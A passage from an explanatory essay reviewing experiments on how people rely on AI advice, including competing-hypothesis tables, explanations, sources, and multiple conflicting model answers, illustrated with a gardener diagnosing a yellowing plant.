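Intelligence analysts have a formal version of Chamberlin's method. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) describe its scientific cousin, John Platt's "strong inference", in which researchers begin with several plausible hypotheses and then gather diagnostic data, meaning data that can tell one from another. Richards Heuer, an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency, developed "analysis of competing hypotheses" along similar lines. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. She then takes one piece of evidence at a time and marks whether it is consistent with each hypothesis. For a yellowing plant, the table might look like this:

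| Evidence | Overwatering | Nitrogen shortage | Root disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaves are yellow | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| All the leaves yellowed at once | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| The roots are white and firm | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| The soil is soggy | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |

She sets aside the first row because it is consistent with every hypothesis and so can't help her choose. She then counts the inconsistencies for each hypothesis, finds none for overwatering and one for each of the other two, and tentatively accepts overwatering. She ranks the hypotheses by the evidence against them because a false hypothesis can easily have a lot of evidence in its favour, as "going up by two" does in Wason's puzzle.

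Analysis of Competing Hypotheses should in principle counter the tendency Koriat and colleagues found to base confidence only on supporting reasons, but it has done little in tests. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a task where the researchers knew how probable each hypothesis was. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made the analysts' judgements less consistent and less accurate. Analysts trained in the method also skipped some of its steps. Martha Whitesmith, in *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis* (2020), reports experiments in which the method had no significant effect on confirmation bias.

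One possible reason is in the last row of the table. Nitrogen shortage and root disease can both occur in soggy soil, but if soggy soil is four times as likely with overwatering as with other causes, the soil alone can raise the probability of overwatering from 50% to 80%. A strict count of inconsistencies ignores this evidence and treats the row as no more useful than the first. It also gives a weak inconsistency the same weight as one that rules out an explanation.

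The experiments suggest that comparing hypotheses in a table doesn't by itself make people more accurate, even when they are professionals and fill in the cells themselves. This matters for language models because a model can easily produce such a table, and it would look rigorous. A model could avoid the counting problem by stating how strongly each piece of evidence favours each cause, but the user would then have to trust those figures.

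### Alternatives that someone else supplies

In most of these experiments, people came up with the alternatives, or at least the reasons for them, whereas a language model supplies both. Schunn and Klahr (1993), in *Self vs. Other-Generated Hypotheses in Scientific Discovery*, distinguish three ways this could matter. Someone else's hypothesis may seem more or less plausible than one's own, people may be more sceptical of it, and they may test it differently.

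*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (Siebert and Siebert, 2023) directly compared writing counterarguments with reading them. Participants read an invented study claiming that firefighters who take risks are better at their jobs, and then learned that it was made up. Of 366 participants, 251 still leaned towards the false claim afterwards. One group of these had to write at least three arguments for the opposite view, and was given one example. Another group read three such arguments and was encouraged to think of more. A control group did an unrelated task. The scores below are average opinions from 1 to 7, where 4 means that attitude to risk makes no difference and higher scores favour risk-takers.

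| | Before | After the false study | After the retraction | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote their own arguments | 4.01 | 5.70 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| Read supplied arguments | 3.99 | 5.60 | 5.40 | 3.87 |
| Control group | 4.06 | 5.55 | 5.27 | 5.25 |

Reading arguments brought people all the way back to their original opinion, while writing them brought people less than halfway back. Reading had about three times the effect of writing (1.36 standard deviations against 0.43, each compared with the control group). Siebert and Siebert suggest that some people were unwilling to make the effort to write arguments, or found it hard to think of any. Koriat and colleagues' volunteers had the same trouble.

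This is the best evidence here that supplied alternatives can work, but the researchers measured opinions, not reasoning. The false study had moved the readers' average by 1.6 points, and the supplied arguments moved it back by 1.5. Both shifts could have happened because people tend to believe the last persuasive text they read. The participants had no strong views about firefighters beforehand, and the researchers measured their opinions straight away. Those who wrote their own arguments changed their opinions less, but they had practised finding arguments, and nobody checked whether that helped them with another false study.

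A follow-up, *Enhancing misinformation correction* (Siebert and Siebert, 2024), used a false article claiming that remote work makes companies more productive. It compared two kinds of supplied argument, but had no group that wrote its own. Some people read arguments that office work is more productive, which is a rival claim. Others read arguments that remote work isn't more productive, which only undermines the original claim. Both kinds reduced the influence of the false article, with no discernible difference between them. A good objection may therefore do as much as a rival claim to change a mistaken opinion. A gardener still needs a rival explanation, because ruling out overwatering doesn't tell her how to treat the plant.

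Other experiments have measured performance on tasks with a right answer. In *Effects of Hypothesis Generation on Hypothesis Testing in Rule-Discovery Tasks*, 108 students tried to discover hidden rules. Some were given a list of hypotheses by the experimenter, some were given one by other students, some wrote their own, and some had no list. Those with the experimenter's list tested hypotheses significantly better than everyone else, including those with a list from other students, so being given a list can't be the only reason they did better. The experimenter knew the rules and may have written a better list. If so, the result applies to a language model only when the model's candidates are good. The result also suggests that generating hypotheses takes effort that people could otherwise spend on testing them.

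However, producing a hypothesis can have its own benefit. People who name the film they think most likely to win an Oscar are less confident in the choice than people who judge someone else's pick, probably because choosing a film makes them think of its competitors. A person who receives a single answer skips that step. A range answer gives her the competing explanations, but it doesn't make her take them seriously. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, look for flaws in them, and then judge them to be weaker. If the gardener is already convinced that she has overwatered her plant, she may read about nitrogen shortage mainly to find out why it is wrong. If she has no opinion yet, she has less to defend, which complicates the common advice to ask users for their own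 view first.

Suggesting tests can also help. *Factors That Affect Confirmation Bias and Success in a Hypothesis Testing Task* describes two experiments with a card game in which players look for a hidden rule. Giving the player a "kibitzer", a partner who interferes, more than doubled how often players found rules. Kibitzers still made a difference in the experiment where every player had some kind of partner, so company alone doesn't explain the effect. A later analysis of the data suggested that kibitzers played cards that revealed more about the rule, and perhaps made players less sure of themselves. For the gardener, the equivalent would be a model that suggests taking the plant out of its pot to look at the roots. That check could count against the diagnosis she favours, and she would see the result for herself.

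## Do an AI's explanations make people think or make them agree?

A language model that gives a single answer usually adds an explanation, such as how overwatering harms a plant. Many researchers hoped that explanations would help people catch an AI's errors, since a wrong answer should often come with bad reasons that people can notice. If they were right, a model might have less need to offer several candidate explanations.

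An explanation of this kind supports the answer, but it may not describe how the model reached it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether people find it coherent and understandable) from its faithfulness (whether it reflects what the model did) and its utility (whether it helps people achieve their goal). An explanation can be plausible without being faithful or useful. For example, a clear paragraph about waterlogged roots won't help the gardener if her plant lacks nitrogen.

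People can score well just by accepting everything from an accurate AI, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that explanations made them think. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by using tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports that in studies of this kind, explanations seemed to make people accept more of the AI's output, whether it was right or wrong, and that people did no better with explanations than with the output alone. When the AI was wrong, they did worse than they would have with no AI.

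### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance on AI isn't inevitable, because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain by checking, often unconsciously. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, the explanation gives people no new reason to check. The researchers think many earlier experiments had this problem. In one, people estimated the calories in a meal from a photo, and to check the AI's explanation they had to estimate the calories in each ingredient it listed.

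Suppose a right diagnosis is worth 10 points to the gardener and the model is right 80% of the time. If she accepts its answer, she can expect 8 points. If she takes the plant out of its pot and examines the roots, she will find the true cause, but the effort takes away 4 points. That leaves 6, so she does better by accepting the model's answer. The table shows how this changes with the effort of checking, the value of a right diagnosis and the model's accuracy.

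| Situation | Points from accepting | Points from checking |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives no explanation, and checking costs 4 | 8 | 6 |
| The model explains at length, and checking still costs 4 | 8 | 6 |
| The model points out a sign she can see at once, so checking costs 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Checking costs 4, but a right diagnosis is worth 30 | 24 | 26 |
| Checking costs 1, but the model is right 95% of the time | 9.5 | 9 |

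Checking is worthwhile if it uses fewer points than the value of a right answer multiplied by the chance that the model is wrong. In the first three rows, that product is 10 × 0.2 = 2 points. If her check would catch only half of the model's errors, the product falls to 1 point, and even the 1-point check only breaks even.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people over-relied on the AI as much with explanations as without them. In harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance, presumably because solving the maze alone took much more work than checking the explanation. Over-reliance also fell when the explanations were easier to understand and when right answers earned more money. Mazes suit explanations unusually well because anyone can see whether a route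 runs into a wall, whereas a gardener who reads an explanation about nitrogen may have nothing so obvious to check.

This account shows why an explanation might fail to help, but doesn't by itself show why one would make people accept more wrong answers. Explanations may do this by making a model seem more reliable. If a fluent paragraph raises the gardener's estimate of the model's accuracy from 80% to 95%, her expected gain from checking drops from 2 points to 0.5, even though the model is no more accurate. She could then be less inclined to check, even if the explanation makes checking easier.

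### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) lets us partly separate these two effects. The researchers asked 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. With each question, participants saw a reply from "Theta", an invented assistant whose text came from ChatGPT and Perplexity in mid-2024. Participants didn't know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some replies gave only the answer, while others added an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

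The first two columns of figures below show how often participants agreed with Theta. The last two, calculated from the first two, show how many questions people would get right with an assistant that is right 50% or 90% of the time, assuming they reacted to each kind of reply as the participants did.

| Included with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Score if it is right 50% of the time | Score if it is right 90% of the time |
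|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People who saw only the answer agreed with Theta more when it was wrong than when it was right, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement whether the answer was right or wrong, as they had with older systems. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

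The best format depends on how accurate the assistant is. If it is right half the time, people score highest with sources alone, but once it is right more than about 57% of the time, they score higher with both sources and an explanation. But if the assistant is right 90% of the time, a person who accepted every answer would score 90% and beat all four groups. Explanations raise scores in the last column mainly by leading people to accept more answers, so a higher score there doesn't show that they thought harder.

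Other measures suggest that they didn't. When Theta was right and gave no sources, adding an explanation raised the average time people spent on the question by only about two seconds, from 1.05 minutes to 1.08. It also cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28%. The explanation may simply have answered their questions, but the share fell almost as far when Theta was wrong, from 65% to 28%.

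Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference. The sources in this study were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Invented or broken links would give people nothing to check but might still make an answer look trustworthy.

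In fact-checking, too, a user can read the model's explanation of its verdict or look at the evidence itself. Warren and colleagues (2026) examine the role each plays when people try to validate an AI's verdict, in a study that forms a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts about half of them in Brazil. People agreed with 70% of these replies, compared with 83% of the wrong replies whose explanations were consistent. So the contradictions did make people less likely to agree, but people still usually accepted an answer that its own explanation refuted. The researchers hadn't planted the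 contradictions, and there were only three, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

Kim and colleagues had earlier watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT itself. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and the person ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. When participants tried the questions again with suggested prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong, they kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. The study was small, but it suggests that giving people the chance to question a model isn't enough to change many of their conclusions.

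### Errors that readers miss

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in explanations to see which ones people notice. Each of 800 participants saw an image, a short description of someone's behaviour, and an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

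| Error in the reasoning | Share of people who reported an error | Average agreement (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| A missing step or premise | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

In the first row, people sometimes reported errors in sound reasoning, so some of the correct reports in the other rows were probably guesses. The question also prompted people to look for an error, which ordinary readers aren't prompted to do. On the other hand, some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to state, in which case overlooking them wasn't a serious failure.

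People who missed an error agreed with the verdict about as much as people who had read sound reasoning (4.08 against 4.21), while those who noticed it agreed less (3.30). Park and colleagues acknowledge that we can't tell from this whether agreement makes people careless. When the researchers added phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5% of people reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording, though agreement and trust hardly changed.

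Missing steps were also the most common fault in the reasoning six current models produced on their own, and the models were worse at detecting them than contradictions or invented details. A second model is therefore an unreliable check for the kind of error people most often miss.

When a single answer leaves out a rival explanation, the omission is probably hard to notice. A gardener can catch a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but if the model never mentions nitrogen, nothing in its paragraph on overwatering looks wrong.

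Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, suggest that a medium length may work best. They asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions, and estimated that people would recognise a wrong answer 54% of the time if it was medium-length, compared with 25% if it was short and 31% if it was long.

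This is weak evidence for any ideal length. Only seven of the answers were wrong, so each length had two or three on average, and one unusually easy question could have produced the pattern. The longest answer was 150 words, which is short for a chatbot. The planted errors were also easier to catch because the researchers changed the conclusion and left the reasoning alone, so a reader could compare the two.

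### Making people think first

If people don't examine explanations on their own, designers can try to make them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that prompt people to think before or while they see an AI's output. For example, a system might make users wait for an explanation or give their own answer first. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary, these features reduced over-reliance but also made people accept fewer correct answers. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for companies that want people to keep using their products.

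Forcing makes the gardener put effort into checking a diagnosis whether or not she would have chosen to, but it doesn't make the checking any easier. If the model is right 95% of the time, she would have to stop and think about twenty diagnoses to have a chance of catching one error.

Deciding first may not be enough either. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to predict which job candidates a company would hire. Participants made their own decision about each candidate, then saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and decided again. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which carried more weight than either of the other two. The researchers told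 them that the AI didn't have this rating.

One group saw only the recommendation. The others also saw one or three lines of reasoning that led to it.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI when both had the same information | Agreed when the person knew more | Gain in accuracy from knowing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| One line | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
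| Three lines | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People who saw the reasoning agreed with the AI more, even when they knew that it lacked the most important fact, so they benefited less from knowing that fact themselves. The loss was two or three points out of eighteen. "Crowds out" therefore overstates the result somewhat, because people still used most of what they knew. When they had no extra information, agreeing more with the AI did no harm, because it was more accurate than they were.

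The gardener often knows things the model doesn't, such as that she moved the plant last week. She could mention the move, but she may not realise it matters. If the model then offers a persuasive explanation based on overwatering, she could give the move less weight than she would have on her own.

Participants questioned the recommendation no more when they saw three lines of reasoning than when they saw one. But all three led to the same conclusion, so we can learn little from this result about answers whose lines of reasoning lead to different conclusions. Participants also got no feedback between decisions, so they had no chance to learn when the AI tended to be wrong.

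### Losing "I don't know"

A person who can't judge an explanation can still decline to answer. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that access to AI advice cut "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The figures come from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which describes five experiments with 3,132 people. The three comparisons cover different sets of participants, because the drop in "I don't know" responses comes from one experiment with 310 people, the rise in confidence from another, and the drop in accuracy from three experiments combined.

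Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. They could leave any question blank or say they didn't know. Some could also consult an AI, though the researchers didn't tell them which model it was or how accurate it would be.

Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In four of the five experiments, they used 18 recorded answers from the model, three for each question, and counted them all as incorrect. But by their own list of acceptable answers, one was right (that a cartoon turtle is green) and another arguably was (that a football team wears white with dark blue trim). Someone who copied the AI every time would therefore have scored about 6%, or 11% if the second answer counts. People with access to the AI scored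 9%.

The fall in accuracy therefore shows the effect of following advice that is nearly always wrong, not the effect of AI on accuracy in general. The researchers argue that following such bad advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, but participants had no way of knowing the advice was bad. Nobody told them after each question that they had got it wrong, and someone whose usual assistant is right most of the time has some reason to trust an unfamiliar one.

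Even so, people got 27% of the questions right without AI, so some of those who followed the AI must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Their average confidence of 76 out of 100 is also hard to justify, because the questions were about obscure details they couldn't check during the task.

Money made people somewhat more careful, as the cost-benefit account predicts. In three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. In one of these experiments, people offered money asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for people not offered money. They answered 16% of the questions correctly instead of 11%, and declined to answer 8% instead of 2%. People offered the same money but no AI declined 41% of the time. At these rates, a person with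 AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, and a person without it would lose about 3 cents.

In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do above search results. Without money at stake, "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1%, much as they had when people chose to ask. The researchers haven't tested whether the same thing happens when the advice is usually right. If it does, the drop would often be an improvement, because people would be giving a correct answer instead of none.

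Each participant who consulted the AI saw only one answer to each question. For the question about the pirate ship, the three recorded answers were a boar, a crocodile and a wolf. All were wrong, but each came with a plausible supporting detail. Someone who read only about the boar had no particular reason to doubt it, but someone who saw all three could have worked out, without knowing anything about the film, that at least two were wrong.

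## What changes when people see several answers from a language model?

Seeing conflicting answers might make people think harder, or it might only make them trust the model less. A few experiments have shown people several answers at once, which comes closer to testing a range answer (one reply that presents several candidates as alternatives) than studies of explanations do. But the answers in those experiments came from repeated attempts or separate systems, not from a single reply.

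### Two passages that disagree

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) began *One vs. Many* by examining how ChatGPT's answers to the same question differ. In September 2023, they asked the GPT-3.5 version 20 questions. They asked each question twice, then rephrased it or asked whether the answer was correct. They found five types of inconsistency among 60 pairs of replies.

| Type | Example with the yellowing plant |
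|---|---|
| Main answer | One reply blames overwatering and the other a nitrogen shortage |
| Amount of detail | Both blame overwatering, but one gives more supporting points |
| Content of detail | Both blame overwatering, but they support it with different points |
| Expansion of detail | Both say that the roots lack oxygen, but only one explains why |
| Paraphrase | Both make the same points in different words |

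Paraphrases were the most common. Only a difference in the main answer gives the reader rival explanations to consider.

The researchers then asked 252 people in the US and UK which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave their own answer, then read one, two or three passages from a fictional assistant called Infomigo. Each passage named either the United Kingdom (correct) or Germany (incorrect). The researchers edited ChatGPT's passages so that they differed only in wording, the main answer and details that depended on it. There were 14 combinations, such as a correct passage followed by an incorrect one, and 18 people read each combination.

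Participants took a comprehension test on the main answer, a detail that depended on it, and a detail that was the same in every passage. They also rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale. The table shows the researchers' regression estimates, in standard deviations, of how conflict between passages affected these measures.

| Measure | Effect of conflict | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
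| Perceived capacity of the AI | −0.16 | −0.23 to −0.09 |
| Comprehension, all three questions | +0.13 | +0.07 to +0.20 |
| Main answer | +0.24 | +0.14 to +0.33 |
| Detail that depended on the main answer | +0.15 | +0.02 to +0.29 |
| Detail that was the same in every passage | Not significant | |

These effects are small. A gain of 0.13 standard deviations would move an average reader from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. When the researchers analysed people who read two passages separately from those who read three, conflict between the passages improved comprehension only for those who read two. They suggest that three passages were too much to read carefully, and that many people went with the majority. One participant felt confident because two of the three passages named Germany, which was the wrong answer.

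### Did the conflict improve comprehension?

There is reason to doubt that it did. Scores rose with the share of passages that named the United Kingdom, which suggests that the researchers marked the main answer against the truth rather than against what each person had read. If so, someone who read only a passage about Germany and remembered it perfectly would still have got the main answer wrong. The test would then measure whether people ended up with the right answer as much as whether they understood the text.

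The plain averages also show no gain, since people whose passages conflicted scored about the same as people whose passages agreed. This comparison was already fair, because right and wrong passages were equally common in both groups and came first equally often. The gain appeared only in the regression, which was meant to separate the effect of conflict from the effect of how many passages were right. No regression can cleanly separate these effects, because passages conflict exactly when some are right and some are wrong. Two passages, for example, conflict only when exactly one of them is right.

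The researchers also resampled their data to estimate the effect of more accurate models, and found that the advantage of two passages over one grew with accuracy. If each passage is right 98% of the time, independently of the other, only about 4% of pairs conflict, so conflict can't explain the advantage at that accuracy. The estimate there depends mostly on the 18 people who read two correct passages and the 18 who read a single correct passage, which is too few to show much. It also seems inconsistent with the researchers' advice to show one answer when a model is more than 90% accurate and two when it is less accurate.

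### Less trust or better judgement?

The experiment gives clearer evidence about reliance. The table shows how many participants switched to the answer that all or most of their passages gave, after starting with a different one. It leaves out pairs of passages that conflicted, since those had no majority.

| Passages | Switched when the passages' answer was right | Switched when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
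| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

When every passage agreed, nearly everyone gave up their own answer, even if it was right. One dissenting passage made people more likely to keep their answer, but by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. The dissent seems to have lowered their trust without helping them tell good advice from bad. The numbers are small, though, and all come from one question.

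Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, found a similar pattern with more participants and more questions. In an online experiment, they gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each person made 50 predictions of one of three kinds: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. The advisers were decision trees, simple statistical models that sort cases by applying a series of tests. Each was right 70% of the time. GPT-4o wrote explanations of their predictions, and participants read the advice one adviser at a time.

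People did better with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Five advisers weren't significantly better than one on any task. The gains look less impressive given that a person who copied a single adviser every time would have scored 70%.

The next table covers people with three advisers, in cases where their first guess differed from the majority's.

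| Task | Switched to a right majority: unanimous | Switched to a right majority: split | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views because a dissenting adviser helped people reject wrong majority answers. But dissent also made people reject more correct ones. In these cases, people's final answers were right 53% to 57% of the time after unanimous advice and 47% to 51% after split advice, both close to chance. The researchers didn't choose which cases would split the advisers, and those cases were probably harder. Even so, the results don't suggest that disagreement made people better at judging which adviser was right.

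People became more confident after unanimous advice and less confident after advice that split two to one. That is an improvement if the split cases are harder, because people should be less confident about harder cases. A gardener who hears two diagnoses may be right to wait before repotting her plant, even if she can't yet tell which to believe.

### Comparing, reading longer or trusting less

If the gain in comprehension that Lee and colleagues reported is real, it has at least three possible causes. Readers may have compared the passages, spent longer reading, or trusted the system less and so thought more for themselves.

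Participants' comments suggest that they compared the answers. One said that the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information". Comprehension also rose only on the two questions whose answers differed between passages. If people had read everything more carefully, they should have done better on the third question too, unless it was so easy that they had little room to improve. But the same pattern could come from marking the main answer against the truth. The researchers don't report how long each group spent reading. The evidence is strongest for lower trust, which shows up both in people's ratings and in how seldom they switched.

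An experiment could separate the three by varying them one at a time:

| What people read | More text | Reason for less trust | Rival answers to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passage | No | No | No |
| One passage and a warning that the system often errs | No | Yes | No |
| Two passages that agree | Yes | No | No |
| Two passages that conflict | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two passages that conflict because someone asked the system to argue for each answer | Yes | No | Yes |

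Lee and colleagues included the first, third and fourth rows. The second would show the effect of a warning alone. The last is the closest to a range answer, because a model that presents overwatering and nitrogen shortage as two possibilities hasn't contradicted itself. Its user may have less reason to distrust it than someone who sees a model give two different diagnoses. The results for conflicting passages may therefore overstate how wary a range answer makes people.

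The test would also need separate questions about what each passage claimed and what is true. Recording reading times or tracking whether people's eyes move back and forth between matching sentences would help show whether they were comparing the passages.

### Ten answers at once

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, wanted to make it obvious that a model's reply is one of many it could have given. They recruited 19 people at a university, mostly graduate students. Each participant first answered one question, about who invented the lightbulb, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, how to balance work and life, or which of three girls in a riddle has an elder brother. They then saw, in varying order, one reply from GPT-4, ten replies, and ten replies with similar sentences highlighted in the same colour.

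Questionnaires on workload, trust and how human the system seemed showed no statistically significant difference between the three displays. With four or five people per question, the study could easily have missed a real effect. It also didn't measure whether anyone's answers improved. Its interviews are more useful, because they show how differently people can interpret the same display.

Several participants treated agreement as a sign that the answer was right. One said that if the main answer kept coming back the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." One person working on the riddle concluded from the disagreement between answers that the model had no idea what it was talking about, but someone who saw varied replies about the lightbulb thought they showed how much the model knew. Another, who had asked about work and life, trusted a set of replies more because "I can always find some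 information that I really approve of." That reaction is a concern if a range of explanations is meant to make people more critical. A gardener who doesn't want to believe she has overwatered her plant could use a list to find a cause she likes better.

The riddle shows how agreement among answers can mislead. Keira is the oldest child in her family, so she can't have an elder brother. Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, so the answer is Clarissa. But eight of the ten replies in the researchers' example begin by naming Keira. Some of these later contradict themselves, but a user who read only the first sentences and counted the names would have wrongly chosen Keira by eight to two. Newer models may solve this riddle easily, but their most common answer to a harder question can still be wrong.

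### Why repeated answers aren't independent witnesses

Getting several answers from one language model is more like asking one neighbour ten times than asking ten neighbours. If ten neighbours each examine a plant and all blame overwatering, their agreement is strong evidence, because they are unlikely to have made the same mistake separately. One neighbour who doesn't know that nitrogen shortage exists will leave it out every time she is asked. Chance affects the wording of a model's answers and sometimes the conclusion, but every answer draws on the same training and the same description of the plant.

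Suppose a model answers questions that each have two possible answers. On 80% of the questions, it gives the right answer 90% of the time. On the other 20%, it gives the wrong answer 90% of the time. A single reply is then right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. The table compares this model with separate witnesses who are each right 74% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated.

| Number of answers, all agreeing | Chance that separate witnesses are right | Chance that the model is right |
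|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 3 | 96% | 80% |
| 10 | More than 99.9% | 80% |

Agreement among the model's replies raises the chance of a right answer from 74% to 80%. Further replies cannot raise it above 80%, because they only show which answer the model gives most often, and that answer is wrong on a fifth of questions. A user who treated the ten replies as independent sources would therefore be almost certain of the answer when she shouldn't be.

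Disagreement between answers is more useful to the user than agreement, because at least one of two incompatible answers must be wrong, however the model produced them. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. A contradiction between two answers shown side by side should be at least as easy to notice as one within a single explanation.

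Asking different models helps if they make different mistakes, but they may share some. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports that 27 of 44 models, from more than a dozen companies, replied "serendipity" at least once in four tries when asked to pick any word. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) describes similar agreement among capable models about which passages of a document matter. Both findings are reasons not to treat each model's answer as fully independent evidence, though neither shows that models make the same factual errors.

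People seem to treat a second AI's agreement as confirmation. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people were more likely to agree with a chatbot's right answers when another AI source confirmed them. If two models share a mistake, their agreement could be just as persuasive.

Tsuchiya and Baba's participants also felt drawn toward the majority. One person with five advisers said that after repeatedly seeing views different from their own, "the majority seemed more correct". Following a majority is sensible when the advisers are fairly accurate and make different mistakes. But anyone can create an artificial majority by copying an AI, as the researchers warn, and copying is easy enough that ten copies of one model could outvote two better models.

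### One summary or many sources

Even when a model gives several answers, it has already summarized the information for the user. With a search engine, she has to open links, compare the pages and put together an answer herself. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) compared these two ways of learning in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Melumad and Yun argue that people develop shallower knowledge from a model's summary, even when it contains the same core facts, because they don't have to find and combine the sources.

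The researchers randomly assigned people to look into a topic, such as growing a vegetable garden (Science News, *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's superficial*), using either a language model or another tool. Participants then wrote advice for a friend. Those who had used a model wrote less informative advice, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*. Some of the experiments gave both groups the same facts, so differences in the information the tools provided can't explain the whole result.

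infoDOCKET (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,501 other people rated the advice without knowing where it came from. They found advice based on a model's summaries less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

Advice is an indirect measure of knowledge, however, because people may know more than they write down. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so people with a stake in the topic might behave differently. Earlier work also supports the general finding. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, reported that language models reduced students' mental effort in a scientific inquiry but made the inquiry shallower.

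None of this compares one explanation with several. A gardener who finds three causes on three websites also chooses which links to open, considers who wrote each page and notices where they disagree. A range answer gives her the three causes without that work. If Melumad and Yun are right about why summaries lead to shallow knowledge, a summary of three explanations could have a similar drawback to a summary of one. An experiment could test this by giving people the same facts as a single answer, as a range answer, or as separate pages to read.

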